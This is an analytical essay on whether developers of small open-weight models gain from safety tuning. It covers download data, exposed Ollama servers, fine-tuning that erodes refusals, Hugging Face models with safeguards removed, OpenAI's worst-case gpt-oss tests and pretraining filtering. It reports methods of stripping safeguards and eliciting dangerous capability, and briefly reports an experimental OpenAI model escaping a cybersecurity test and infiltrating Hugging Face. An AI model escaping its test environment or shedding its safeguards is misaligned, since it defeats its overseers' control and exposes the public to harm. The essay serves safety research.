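No one has a complete count of requests to open models, because many never leave the user's machine. Researchers mostly count downloads from Hugging Face instead, the main website for sharing open models. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) argues that download counts are by far the most reliable measure of adoption available, once researchers filter out repeated automatic downloads and models that hardly anyone uses.

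Small open models are downloaded far more than large ones. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracked about 1,500 of the main open language models. Those with fewer than 10 billion parameters accounted for about 75 percent of all downloads, and those with 7 to 9 billion alone accounted for 33.8 percent. In February 2026, six Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters were downloaded 32.9 million times, about as many as the combined total for the models of six competing organizations, including OpenAI, NVIDIA and Mistral.

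But downloads are an imperfect measure of use. Lambert and Brand count any request to the servers that host the model files, so a company's automated software tests can download the same small model repeatedly, while another company may download a large model once and serve it to all its customers. Both effects make small models look more popular relative to large ones than they are. Small models also get more downloads partly because developers release more of them. Hugging Face (2026) used Lambert and Brand's data to compare the most popular models of each size and found that those with 1 to 9 billion parameters had only about four times as many downloads as those with over 100 billion. If harmful requests followed the same ratio, the break-even point would be about 5 percent.

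Among hosted models, however, open models with fewer than 15 billion parameters are losing share to larger ones, according to *State of AI* (2026). That finding is based on 100 trillion tokens processed through OpenRouter, a service through which customers can use models from many developers. Total use of the smaller models may still be growing, because the market is growing. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) reports that OpenRouter's weekly volume rose from 12 billion tokens in February 2024 to 164 trillion by October 2026, so use of a group of models that lost nine-tenths of its share over that period would still have grown more than a thousandfold.

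OpenRouter also can't count what people run on their own machines, which is where small models are most useful. *State of AI* acknowledges that total use of small models may have grown while their share on OpenRouter fell. *The Misunderstood Small Model Market*, from Mozilla.ai, likewise disputes that the decline shows falling use. The available data show that small models are very widely distributed, but not how many harmful requests they receive for each one sent to a large model, so the 5 percent figure is only an illustration.

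### Models that strangers can reach

Some self-hosted models are visible from the internet. Ollama, a free program for running models on one's own hardware, can be reached only from the host computer by default, but changing one setting opens it to the whole internet. *Silent Brothers*, a January 2026 study by SentinelLABS, the research arm of the security company SentinelOne, describes a search for these exposed machines with Censys, a company that scans the internet. The search found 175,108 of them in 130 countries over 293 days.

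Most of these machines were reachable only now and then. Thirty-six percent appeared in a single observation, while 13 percent accounted for nearly 76 percent of all observations. About 23,000 machines were consistently reachable, close to the 21,100 that Censys' *Ollama Drama* (2025) reports from a single-day scan. These smaller counts are better than the total for estimating how much capacity is available to a stranger at any moment.

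The machines mostly ran models that fit on ordinary hardware. Models with 8 to 14 billion parameters were the most common, on 26 percent of machines, followed closely by those with 1 to 3 billion and 4 to 7 billion. About 48 percent of the machines advertised tool use, such as running code or calling other software.

SentinelLABS points out that a stranger could use an exposed machine to write spam, phishing messages or disinformation for free while the owner pays for the electricity. No company monitors the requests, and because many of the machines are on home networks, the traffic may look like an ordinary household's. SentinelLABS could not link 16 to 19 percent of the machines to a type of network, which makes it harder to find someone who could shut them down.

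But the study describes what people could do with these machines and doesn't record anyone doing it. It found 201 machines, about 0.1 percent of the total, with standard instructions telling the model to ignore its safeguards. That count is a minimum because the researchers could see only some machines' instructions and didn't include models published with their safeguards already removed. The exposed machines also aren't a representative sample of self-hosted models, since a careful owner's machine wouldn't appear in the scan.

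### Prototypes and real attacks

Reports of malware that uses open models can make the threat look more advanced than it is, because researchers wrote some of the malware. In August 2025, the security company ESET reported PromptLock, a ransomware program that used OpenAI's open gpt-oss-20b model to write its scripts. PromptLock turned out to be an experiment by researchers at New York University. A month earlier, Ukraine's computer emergency response team had reported a real attack, in which attackers emailed government officials LameHug, a program that got its commands from an open Qwen model made for writing code.

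PromptLock shows that an open model can do this kind of work, and LameHug shows that attackers have tried it. Neither is evidence about small models, because PromptLock uses an OpenAI model with about 21 billion parameters and LameHug uses a Qwen model with 32 billion.

The most recent evidence of real attacks has the same limitation. On November 24, the NCSC said it had seen AI-assisted attacks rise since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). It attributed the rise largely to hacking software originally made for testing defenses, combined with "cheap, capable open models" or illegally resold access to closed ones. One such program, Artex, was reportedly used in a breach at the European Commission in October.

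The NCSC did not give the size of the models, and open models can be large. Lawfare describes open models as extremely useful for coordinating hacking tasks, but its example is Kimi 2.5, which an independent evaluation compared with the frontier models of its day. These attacks may therefore be better evidence about the largest open models than about models small enough to run on a phone.

The NCSC's remarks do support one part of the argument about total harm. It said that none of the weaknesses being exploited were new and that the tools gave typical attackers no capability they couldn't already get. The tools made attacks faster, more persistent and cheaper. An AI system can therefore increase the number of attacks without making any single attack more sophisticated, and a test that measures only new capabilities would miss this.

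Direct evidence of everyday misuse is harder to find. A company that hosts a model can study how people abuse it, as Anthropic does, and use what it learns to improve its filters. Nobody has equivalent records for a model on a private laptop. A harassing message doesn't show which model wrote it, if any did. The lack of recorded cases is therefore weak evidence that small models are harmless, and it also prevents anyone from reliably estimating the harm they do.

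### If refused users go elsewhere

The most serious objection is that people who want harmful text have many other ways to get it. If one small model refuses to write a scam message, the scammer can download another. A widely available substitute brings *u* close to zero, so extra safety training on one model prevents very little.

People probably do switch models when one refuses. Hall (2026), in *China’s open AI models are testing America’s approach to AI safety*, describes how an experimental OpenAI model broke out of a cybersecurity test in the summer of 2026 and infiltrated Hugging Face. Hugging Face first tried to investigate with commercial American models, but they refused to analyze some of the malicious code, so it used a Chinese open-weight model instead. Hugging Face had a legitimate purpose, but an attacker could do the same. Similarly, Ion Stoica, a computer scientist at the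 University of California, Berkeley, told Hall that restrictions on American developers of frontier models are unlikely to stop malicious people elsewhere from getting comparable models.

Published safety tests could help attackers choose a substitute model. Pal acknowledges that his results could guide an attacker to models with weaker safeguards, though he thinks the benefit to people choosing a model for legitimate use is greater. If attackers choose this way, the models that refuse least will also receive a larger share of harmful requests.

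The effect of switching is easy to add to the calculation. If a fraction *f* of the people a model refuses get an equally harmful answer elsewhere, the share of harmful requests for which better training prevents harm is

(*c*before − *c*after) × (1 − *f*)

Suppose a developer lowers a model's compliance with harmful requests from 16.0 to 3.4 percent. If none of the refused users find a substitute, this prevents harm from 12.6 of every 100 harmful requests. If nine in ten do, it prevents harm from only about 1.3.

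But *f* varies from person to person. Someone at risk of self-harm who asks a chatbot a question usually takes the answer they get, rather than comparing models to find one that will give a dangerous answer. Without a bad reply, they might get a better reply, a search page with a helpline number or a conversation with a friend, all of which are safer. For accidental harm of this kind, *f* is probably close to zero.

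People at risk can account for most of the benefit even when they are a minority of users. Suppose 80 of every 100 harmful requests come from people who mean to do harm, nine in ten of whom would switch, and 20 come from people at risk who would not. The same improvement in training prevents harm from 1 of the deliberate requests and 2.5 of the others, so about 70 percent of the benefit comes from the 20 requests by people at risk.

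Declining to write a scam message is enough to avoid helping the scammer, but a flat refusal may leave a person in distress without support. Training examples for requests from people in distress therefore need to show a warm, useful answer that says where to find help, and testers need to judge the quality of the reply as well as whether the model complied.

Substitution, like any comparison with what is already available, is also a weaker excuse when many developers use it. If all the developers of popular small models trained them well, a scammer would have fewer convenient substitutes, although older models would remain on private disks. Many people would also want a model to refuse some requests, most clearly those for sexual content about minors, even if the user could easily get the same thing elsewhere. The formula for total harm doesn't include a developer's responsibility for what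 its own model produces.

### What else limits a fraudster

Another objection is that writing is a small part of most crimes. A fraudster also needs a list of victims, a way to reach them, and accounts to receive the money. If writing is a tenth of his costs and a model makes it free, the same budget pays for only about 11 percent more fraud. Anthropic gave this objection some support when it analyzed misuse of AI models and concluded that what now separates high-risk from low-risk attackers is "no longer technical skill but orchestration", meaning how well they coordinate the work.

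The objection is probably right about mass spam, where one text can go to a million people. It is weaker where each victim gets different messages, or where the fraudster has to keep up a conversation in a language he doesn't speak, because writing is a much larger share of the work. If writing were half the cost of a fraud, making it free would double the amount of fraud the same budget could pay for. Writing can also be nearly all the work in harassment, since the messages themselves are the harm.

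### How many small models could do harm at all

theCUBE Research reports that models with fewer than a billion parameters account for 83 percent of all-time Hugging Face downloads, among models that declare a size. This is weak evidence for the argument about total harm, because many of these small models don't generate text and so can't write a scam message. Friedman (2026), in *Reading Hugging Face’s Download Distribution as a Signal About Compute Markets*, found that the most popular model in July 2026, with 255.4 million downloads, turns sentences into lists of numbers so that software can compare them. The most downloaded model in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) detects explicit images.

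Lambert and Brand's figure of 75 percent is much better evidence because they left out models of this kind and counted only those that generate text. Even text-generating models often do narrow work. A company may use a 3-billion-parameter chat model only to sort invoices, and almost none of its requests will be harmful. If a small model had four times the traffic of a large one but its requests were a quarter as likely to be harmful, both would receive the same number of harmful requests, and the break-even point would return to 21 percent.

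However, a developer that publishes a general chat model can't assume narrow use, because anyone can use it for anything. The objection is strongest for models that can do only one task. For example, a classifier that outputs one of five labels needs no refusal training, regardless of its size or how many people download it.

### One flaw in every copy

When many people run the same model, every copy has the same flaws. SentinelLABS found that the machines in its survey, though spread across thousands of networks, mostly ran a few models. Llama, Qwen2 and Gemma 2 were the most common families by every measure it used, and 48 percent of the machines had models in the same compressed format. SentinelLABS calls this a monoculture and warns that a flaw in how a compressed model handles certain text could affect a large share of the exposed machines at once.

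Flaws in safety training can spread in the same way. If a common way of asking about self-harm gets a dangerous answer from one copy, it will tend to get one from the others too. Popular models are also the starting point for many others and may pass on their weaknesses. Hugging Face counts more than 113,000 models derived from Alibaba's Qwen family.

Early fixes are also more valuable when a harm repeats across many copies of an open model, because the developer can't recall the weights. A later fix will miss many copies, since interest in an open model tends to peak almost immediately after release and lasts about six weeks on average, according to Hugging Face. Old versions can stay in use for a long time. Gemma 2 was still among the three most common families in a survey that ran until late 2025, although Google had released Gemma 3 in March of that year.

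The fix takes the same amount of work however many copies of the model are running. If two days of work on a model's answers about self-harm would prevent one serious injury for every 10 million users, it would prevent ten among 100 million users. A developer therefore has a good reason to put more of this work into a popular small model than into a stronger one with few users.

### Reach in the EU code

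The European Commission's code of practice lists dependence on a model's reach among the characteristics that contribute to a systemic risk. It also lists the number of users and the ability to run a model at high volume as possible sources of such risk. Its examples of risks for developers to consider include risks to public mental health and risks from child sexual abuse material, neither of which requires a frontier model.

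But these only add to a risk that already qualifies. To count as systemic, a risk must also be specific to "high-impact capabilities", which the experts who chaired the drafting describe as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Wide use therefore can't bring a weak model within the code's scope, though it can make a frontier model's risks more serious under the code.

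## What fine-tuning does to a developer's safety work

Many people who use an open model run a version that someone else has trained further. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* traced 146 descendants of a single IBM model on Hugging Face, over five generations. Further-trained versions may lack the safety behavior that the original developer worked on.

Further training can make a model less safe in three ways. Someone who trains it for an ordinary task, such as answering legal questions, can weaken its refusals by accident. Someone can also remove the refusals on purpose. Finally, training can make the model better at dangerous work than it was at release. More refusal training by the original developer helps against accidental loss, but it does little against deliberate removal and nothing about added capability.

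### Losing refusals by accident

Qi, Zeng and colleagues drew attention to the accidental loss of safety training in 2023 with *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!* They found that about 100 harmful examples could undo this training and that ordinary, harmless instruction data also weakened it, according to *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning* (Hsiung, Pang and colleagues, 2025).

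Some newer results look much worse. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, trained two chat models on harmless examples from Alpaca, a public collection of everyday instructions and answers. They compared training all of a model's weights with LoRA, which trains only a small correction. The results, in percent, were:

| Model and method | Attack success before | After 100 examples | After 5,000 examples | MMLU before | MMLU after 100 | MMLU after 5,000 |
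|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, all weights | 6.2 | 75.4 | 71.2 | 68.6 | 55.0 | 28.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, LoRA | 6.2 | 2.4 | 44.8 | 68.6 | 68.2 | 65.3 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, all weights | 7.3 | 63.6 | 57.9 | 74.3 | 69.7 | 50.6 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, LoRA | 7.3 | 4.5 | 9.1 | 74.3 | 74.2 | 71.7 |

Some of the models with the highest attack success rates were hardly usable. After 5,000 examples, the fully trained Llama scored 28.0 percent on MMLU, where random guessing gets 25. A builder (someone who adapts a released model for their own use) would notice that and change the settings. But the fully trained Qwen lost less than 5 points on MMLU after 100 examples, while its attack success rate rose to 63.6 percent. A builder who checked only general ability could easily miss that rise.

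Guo, Chen and colleagues conclude that a fine-tuned model still recognizes harmful requests, but that this recognition no longer controls its answer. The fine-tuned Llama recovered 97 percent of its preference for refusing when they copied the safe model's final-layer activity into it. Repair therefore takes little data. Ten safety examples brought the attack success rate back to zero after training on 100 harmless examples, and 50 were enough after 5,000. A developer who does this should also check for over-refusal, because ten flat refusals were enough to cause it in Xie and colleagues' tests.

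### How much a careful builder loses

A builder with a real product usually chooses training settings by how well the model does its task. Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, did the same. They trained four small models with LoRA on tasks with checkable answers, then asked them 1,840 unsafe questions. For the most accurate version of each model, the share of answers that a judge model marked as harmful, in percent, was:

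| Model | Before | School mathematics | Science with reasoning | Yes-or-no reading questions | Multiple-choice science |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 9.4 | 11.2 | 10.8 | 17.1 | 10.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.1 | 6.9 | 3.6 | 7.8 | 6.5 |
| Qwen3 4B | 27.0 | 8.5 | 14.2 | 5.2 | 48.7 |
| Qwen3 8B | 6.8 | 7.0 | 5.7 | 7.1 | 35.8 |

Most of these changes are small, and the 4-billion-parameter Qwen usually became safer. The two largest increases are probably judging errors. Models trained on multiple-choice questions learned to reply with a single letter, even to unsafe questions, and the judge marked many of those letters as harmful. The yes-or-no results may have the same problem.

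Only the 1-billion-parameter Llama became more harmful on average across tasks and settings. That fits the idea that very small models lose safety more easily, but the evidence is from a single model. Harmfulness generally rose in the first one or two passes through the training data and fell later, so a builder who stops early to save money might release a less safe model than one who trains longer.

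These measurements are also unstable. Vishnubhotla and colleagues found that after mathematics training, the 8-billion-parameter Llama was safer on one set of questions and less safe on another. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) showed that even changing how randomly a model chooses its words can substantially change its safety score.

Published models provide more direct evidence. In *Safety Direction Adapter*, Han and Takahashi (2026) compared seven descendants of Llama 3.2 1B and four of Qwen3 1.7B with the original chat models on 15 public tests. On scales of 0 to 100, the Llama descendants lost an average of 3.1 points for safety and 0.6 for declining to help with cyberattacks. Han and Takahashi report larger losses, 4.9 and 4.8 points respectively, because they include Meta's base model, which had no chat training and so had no refusals to lose.

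Individual models varied widely around these averages. One Llama descendant lost 14 points for safety and 30 for cyberattacks, while another gained 6 and 12. The Qwen descendants became slightly safer on average, but their score for answering harmless requests fell by 20 points, so fine-tuning can make a small model less useful as well as less safe. Because descendants can score better or worse than the original, a builder can't assume they behave like it. The sample doesn't show what a typical descendant is like, since Han and Takahashi chose well-documented models and deliberately included some that people had made unsafe.

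### Losses that pass down a chain

A builder who starts from another builder's model inherits whatever damage it already has. Chen, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Fundamental Safety-Capability Trade-offs in Fine-tuning Large Language Models*, derived a limit on how much damage one round of training can do. Let *G* be how much worse a model fits its original safety examples than an ideal model would. If a builder keeps the new weights within a distance *ε* of the old ones, then

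*G*after ≤ *G*before + *L* × *ε*

where *L* is the fastest rate at which the fit can worsen as the weights move. Over a chain of *k* builders, the distances can add up, so the limit becomes

*G*final ≤ *G*original + *L* × (*ε*₁ + *ε*₂ + ... + *ε*ₖ)

as long as *L* holds over the whole distance. The original developer determines *G*original and has some influence over *L*, but the builders decide how far the weights move. This is only an upper limit, and a round of training may do no damage at all. Chen and colleagues also tested their theory with general instructions in place of safety examples, so their experiments show how well a model keeps earlier training rather than whether it still refuses.

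Experiments with successive rounds of fine-tuning found large safety losses. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *SafeAnchor*, fine-tuned two 7-billion-parameter models on medicine, then law, then code, using 5,000 examples per subject. A combined score for refusals, truthfulness and lack of bias fell from 91.4 to 43.6 for Llama 2 and from 88.7 to 39.2 for Mistral. If each round had removed the same share of the remaining score, that share would have been between a fifth and a quarter.

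Some rounds of fine-tuning damage a model's safety training more than others. In *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*, Ruellan and Benavides-Prado (2026) trained Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B on code, German summaries and science questions in all six possible orders. Both models complied with more harmful requests afterward, and the size of the increase depended largely on the last task. A safety test after one round of fine-tuning is therefore weak evidence about the model's safety after the next.

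Builders can limit the damage by mixing safety examples into each round. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado added 500 to every 5,000 task examples and trained the model to minimize

task loss + *β* × (loss on supplied safe answers) + *α* × (difference from the original model's outputs)

With only the *β* term, Mistral's harmful compliance rate fell 51.1 points below the original model's, but its over-refusal rate rose by 53.4 points on a difficult test. With only the *α* term, harmful compliance fell by 5.4 points and over-refusal rose by 5.1. The *α* term mostly preserves the original developer's work, good or bad, so it suits a builder whose starting model is already well tuned. Scores on the three tasks hardly changed, so a builder who checked only those scores would miss the extra refusals.

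### Whether heavier safety tuning lasts longer

If harmless training erased all safety tuning equally, a developer would have little reason to do more than the minimum on a model that others will modify. Hsiung and colleagues tested this by giving Llama 2 7B different amounts of safety data and then training it further. The share of harmful answers, in percent, was:

| Safety examples | Before further training | After everyday instructions | After dialogue summaries | After 100 harmful examples |
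|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.3 | 55.3 | 55.7 | 75.3 |
| 1,000 | 21.7 | 56.3 | 48.7 | 76.3 |
| 5,000 | 6.7 | 41.3 | 36.7 | 66.7 |
| About 7,700 | 3.3 | 32.3 | 29.7 | 64.0 |

Before further training, the full safety set reduced harmful answers by 60 points compared with no safety data. Training on everyday instructions left 23 points of that reduction, or 38 percent, and training on dialogue summaries left 43 percent. With only 1,000 safety examples, the benefit disappeared after training on everyday instructions. Light safety tuning can therefore look fairly good at release and still provide almost no benefit to builders who train the model further. The larger Llama 2 13B showed a similar pattern. After training on everyday instructions, only the full safety set left it safer than no safety data at all.

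Heavier safety tuning helped much less when someone deliberately tried to remove it. After training on 100 harmful examples, the model with the most safety data still gave harmful answers to 64 percent of requests, 11 percentage points less than the model with no safety data.

Guo, Chen and colleagues found a smaller and less consistent advantage from heavier safety tuning. They gave the Llama and Qwen chat models either 256 additional safety examples (light tuning) or 10,000 (heavy tuning), and both amounts reduced attack success to zero. After full fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples, attack success rose to 85.7 percent for the lightly tuned Llama and 59.6 percent for the heavily tuned one. For Qwen, the figures were 72.4 and 67.5 percent. Heavy tuning also made more of Llama's safety behavior recoverable. When the researchers made every reply from the fine-tuned Llama begin with an apology,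 attack success fell to 34.9 percent with light safety tuning and 2.1 percent with heavy safety tuning.

A perfect safety score at release poorly predicted how well the safety tuning would survive later fine-tuning. After LoRA fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples, the attack success rate of Meta's own version of Llama fell from 6.2 to 2.4 percent, while the rates for the two versions that had started at zero rose to 24.5 and 11.0 percent. A developer that wants its safety work to survive has to fine-tune a few copies on ordinary tasks before release and retest them.

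The content of the safety data matters as well as the amount. Hsiung and colleagues found that safety tuning held up better, by up to 10.3 percentage points, when its examples were unlike the later training data. A developer can't know what every builder will train on, so it would probably do best with varied safety examples.

Developers can also help builders repair their models, for example by publishing a small set of safety examples along with the weights. In Hsiung and colleagues' experiments, making such examples 3 percent of the dialogue data reduced harmful answers from 29.7 to 2.7 percent for the heavily tuned Llama 2 7B. With everyday instructions, harmful answers fell only from 32.3 to 21.7 percent.

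Han and Takahashi propose a repair that needs no training. They calculate a small correction from the original chat model and add it to models derived from it. The calculation takes one or two minutes on a single older GPU. On the Llama models, the correction raised the safety score by 8.5 points on average, with little change in how often the models refused harmless requests. On the Qwen models, the versions that improved safety most tended to increase those refusals or reduce general ability. Han and Takahashi don't claim that the correction withstands deliberate attempts to defeat it, and they warn that publishing such corrections could also help people weaken a model.

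### Deliberate removal

Removing a model's refusals takes little effort for someone with the right skills, and everyone else can download the result. Stokel-Walker (2026) reports in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* that more than 6,500 models on Hugging Face in July 2026 had tags indicating that someone had removed their safeguards. The site took down one that its maker had marketed for cyberattacks, but many others were still available in November.

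That is only about a third of 1 percent of the 1.86 million models that *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* counted a year earlier. The share among chat models must be higher, because many of the 1.86 million don't generate text. The count also misses models whose makers didn't tag them. But the share matters less than the number, because one good modified version of a popular model is enough for everyone who wants it. The count doesn't measure misuse, because some people have legitimate reasons to want a model that doesn't refuse, such as analyzing malicious code.

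Larger models are no less vulnerable to losing their safeguards through fine-tuning. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* describes an earlier experiment on Llama 2 models of up to 70 billion parameters, in which cheap training reduced refusals of unsafe instructions from 100 percent to about 1 percent. In the Safety Gap Toolkit's results, compliance with unsafe requests was also high at every model size once the safeguards were removed. When OpenAI removed refusals from its own gpt-oss model, the model refused almost nothing and kept its general abilities.

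### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

Modifying a model can also make it more dangerous by increasing what it knows or can do. Before OpenAI released its gpt-oss models in August 2025, it tried to estimate how large that increase could be. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) acted as an attacker with technical expertise and millions of dollars' worth of computing. They removed the model's refusals, then trained one version to be as capable as possible in biology and another in cybersecurity.

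Wallace and colleagues tested only gpt-oss-120b, the larger of the two models. Their result serves as an upper bound for the smaller gpt-oss-20b, and developers often use such bounds to clear weaker models in a family. This bound is more convincing than most because they measured the larger model without its safeguards and after the kind of training an attacker might do. But the smaller model is cheaper to modify and run, so more people could attempt the same kind of training.

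The main comparison was with o3, a closed model that OpenAI had judged to be below its "High" risk level. In biology, a model reaches High if it can give novices meaningful help in creating known threats. The modified gpt-oss scored one point higher than o3 on a test of practical laboratory knowledge and lower on OpenAI's three other biology tests. On four tests from the nonprofit SecureBio, the two models scored about the same on average.

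Much of the improvement in biology came from removing refusals and from better use of a web browser. On one set of long written questions, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer, while the modified model beat the experts' score of about 20 percent. The modified model was still worse than human experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures, even though Wallace and colleagues had trained it specifically for that.

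Training the model for cyberattacks achieved very little. Its score on professional-level hacking challenges rose slightly, by an amount that chance could explain, and stayed below o3's. In simulated networks, where it had to carry out a whole attack, it never succeeded without hints. The training had no refusals to remove, because the released version had never refused these tasks, and most failures came from general weaknesses such as poor time management. Repeated attempts helped, but Wallace and colleagues estimate that the model would need 367 tries to have a 75 percent chance of solving a professional-level challenge. That many attempts may be practical for someone searching public code for flaws, but they would probably expose someone attacking a live system.

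OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) says that the company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that the modified model did not reach High in either domain. OpenAI also found that other open models already scored at or near the level of gpt-oss-120b on most of the biology tests. Wallace and colleagues had not modified those models, so the comparison probably overstates how much gpt-oss added.

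The test could still have missed something, because Wallace and colleagues used simple tools and fairly small training sets and did not put back the biology documents that OpenAI had removed before pretraining. Their conclusion also applies only to a model from 2025. They warn that even small open models might eventually reach High, and that a series of releases could reach it without any single release being a clear step up.

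### Training on a stronger model's answers

A model can also gain ability by training on a stronger model's outputs, as DeepSeek's version of Qwen2.5 32B did. In *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning On Safeguarded Outputs* (2026), Kaunismaa and colleagues studied a more worrying case by training open models on harmless answers from a frontier model with its safeguards in place. On tasks related to dangerous chemistry, the training closed about 40 percent of the gap between the open model and a frontier model without safeguards.

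Wallace and colleagues got no such benefit in cybersecurity when they trained gpt-oss on successful solutions that a precursor of o3 had produced for hacking challenges. They then had gpt-oss rewrite the solutions in its own words, which didn't help either. One likely reason is that gpt-oss had already been trained extensively in reasoning and using tools, so it had less to learn from another model's examples. A small model with little such training could gain much more.

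This is another way a small model can come to exceed its scores at release, and its developer can't stop people from using a competitor's model as the teacher. If Kaunismaa and colleagues' result holds more widely, filters on the stronger model won't fully prevent this, because each answer is harmless on its own.

### Is tuning a small open model wasted?

Safety tuning on a small open model can still be useful, even if anyone can remove it. Some people argue that it is wasted for that reason, and they are right about a determined misuser, who can download a modified version in minutes. But it can protect someone who runs the original model and asks it about self-harm, because that person has no reason to look for a version without safeguards. It can also help a company that adapts the model in good faith and would prefer to keep its refusals.

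A rough calculation shows how much of the benefit survives. Suppose safety tuning lowers a model's compliance with harmful requests from 16.0 to 3.4 percent, as in the earlier example. Of every 100 harmful requests, 60 go to the original model, 30 to versions that builders made in good faith, and 10 to versions without safeguards. If the good-faith versions keep 40 percent of the benefit, about what Hsiung and colleagues measured with the full safety set, the tuning prevents

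0.126 × (60 + 0.4 × 30 + 0 × 10) = 9.1 harmful answers

If nobody modified the model, it would prevent 12.6. If half of the requests went to versions without safeguards, 35% to the original and 15% to good-faith versions, it would still prevent about 5. These figures would be lower if some refused users got the same answer elsewhere.

The calculation counts all harmful answers equally, so it is misleading about weapons. With weapons, most of the potential harm comes from the few people determined enough to find or make a version of the model without safeguards, and refusal training does almost nothing to stop them. They are limited by what the model knows and can do once the refusals are gone.

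For these harms, a developer should therefore put less effort into teaching refusals and more into work that removing the refusals can't undo. Before release, it can train a copy as an attacker would, measure the result, and decide whether to publish the weights. It can't base that decision on a refusal rate, because the gpt-oss model that scored zero on the biology questions and the one that beat the experts differed only in training that an attacker could do. The developer can also keep dangerous knowledge out of the model.

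### Filtering the pretraining data

O'Brien and colleagues tested that approach in *Deep Ignorance*. They filtered documents about dangerous biology out of the pretraining data and trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of text about biological threats, whereas earlier safeguards added after pretraining had typically failed within a few dozen steps. The filtering caused no measurable loss in unrelated abilities.

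OpenAI tried a milder version, with less encouraging results. It roughly halved the data from several biology-related sources for gpt-oss, but the model did as well on biology tests as o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability whose data OpenAI had not reduced in this way. The two results are compatible, because if a fact appears in 100 documents, halving them still leaves 50 from which the model can learn it. A developer that wants a model not to know something has to remove nearly every document that contains it, which is much harder than reducing their number. The two OpenAI models may also differ in other ways that hide an effect.

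A developer that pretrains models of several sizes on the same data has to filter that data only once, so the small models add no filtering work. But small models often learn from the outputs of larger ones, as Meta's Llama 3.2 models did. If the larger model has the dangerous knowledge, the developer must filter those outputs too.

A developer also can't apply filtering to a model it has already trained, and a company that builds on someone else's base model has to accept that model's knowledge. Filtering does nothing about harms that need no special knowledge, such as encouraging self-harm or writing a scam message. O'Brien and colleagues also found that a filtered model can still use dangerous information when someone supplies it, for example through a search tool. An attacker who connects a small model to the web can recover some of what the filter removed, so the developer's worst-case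 test has to include web search.
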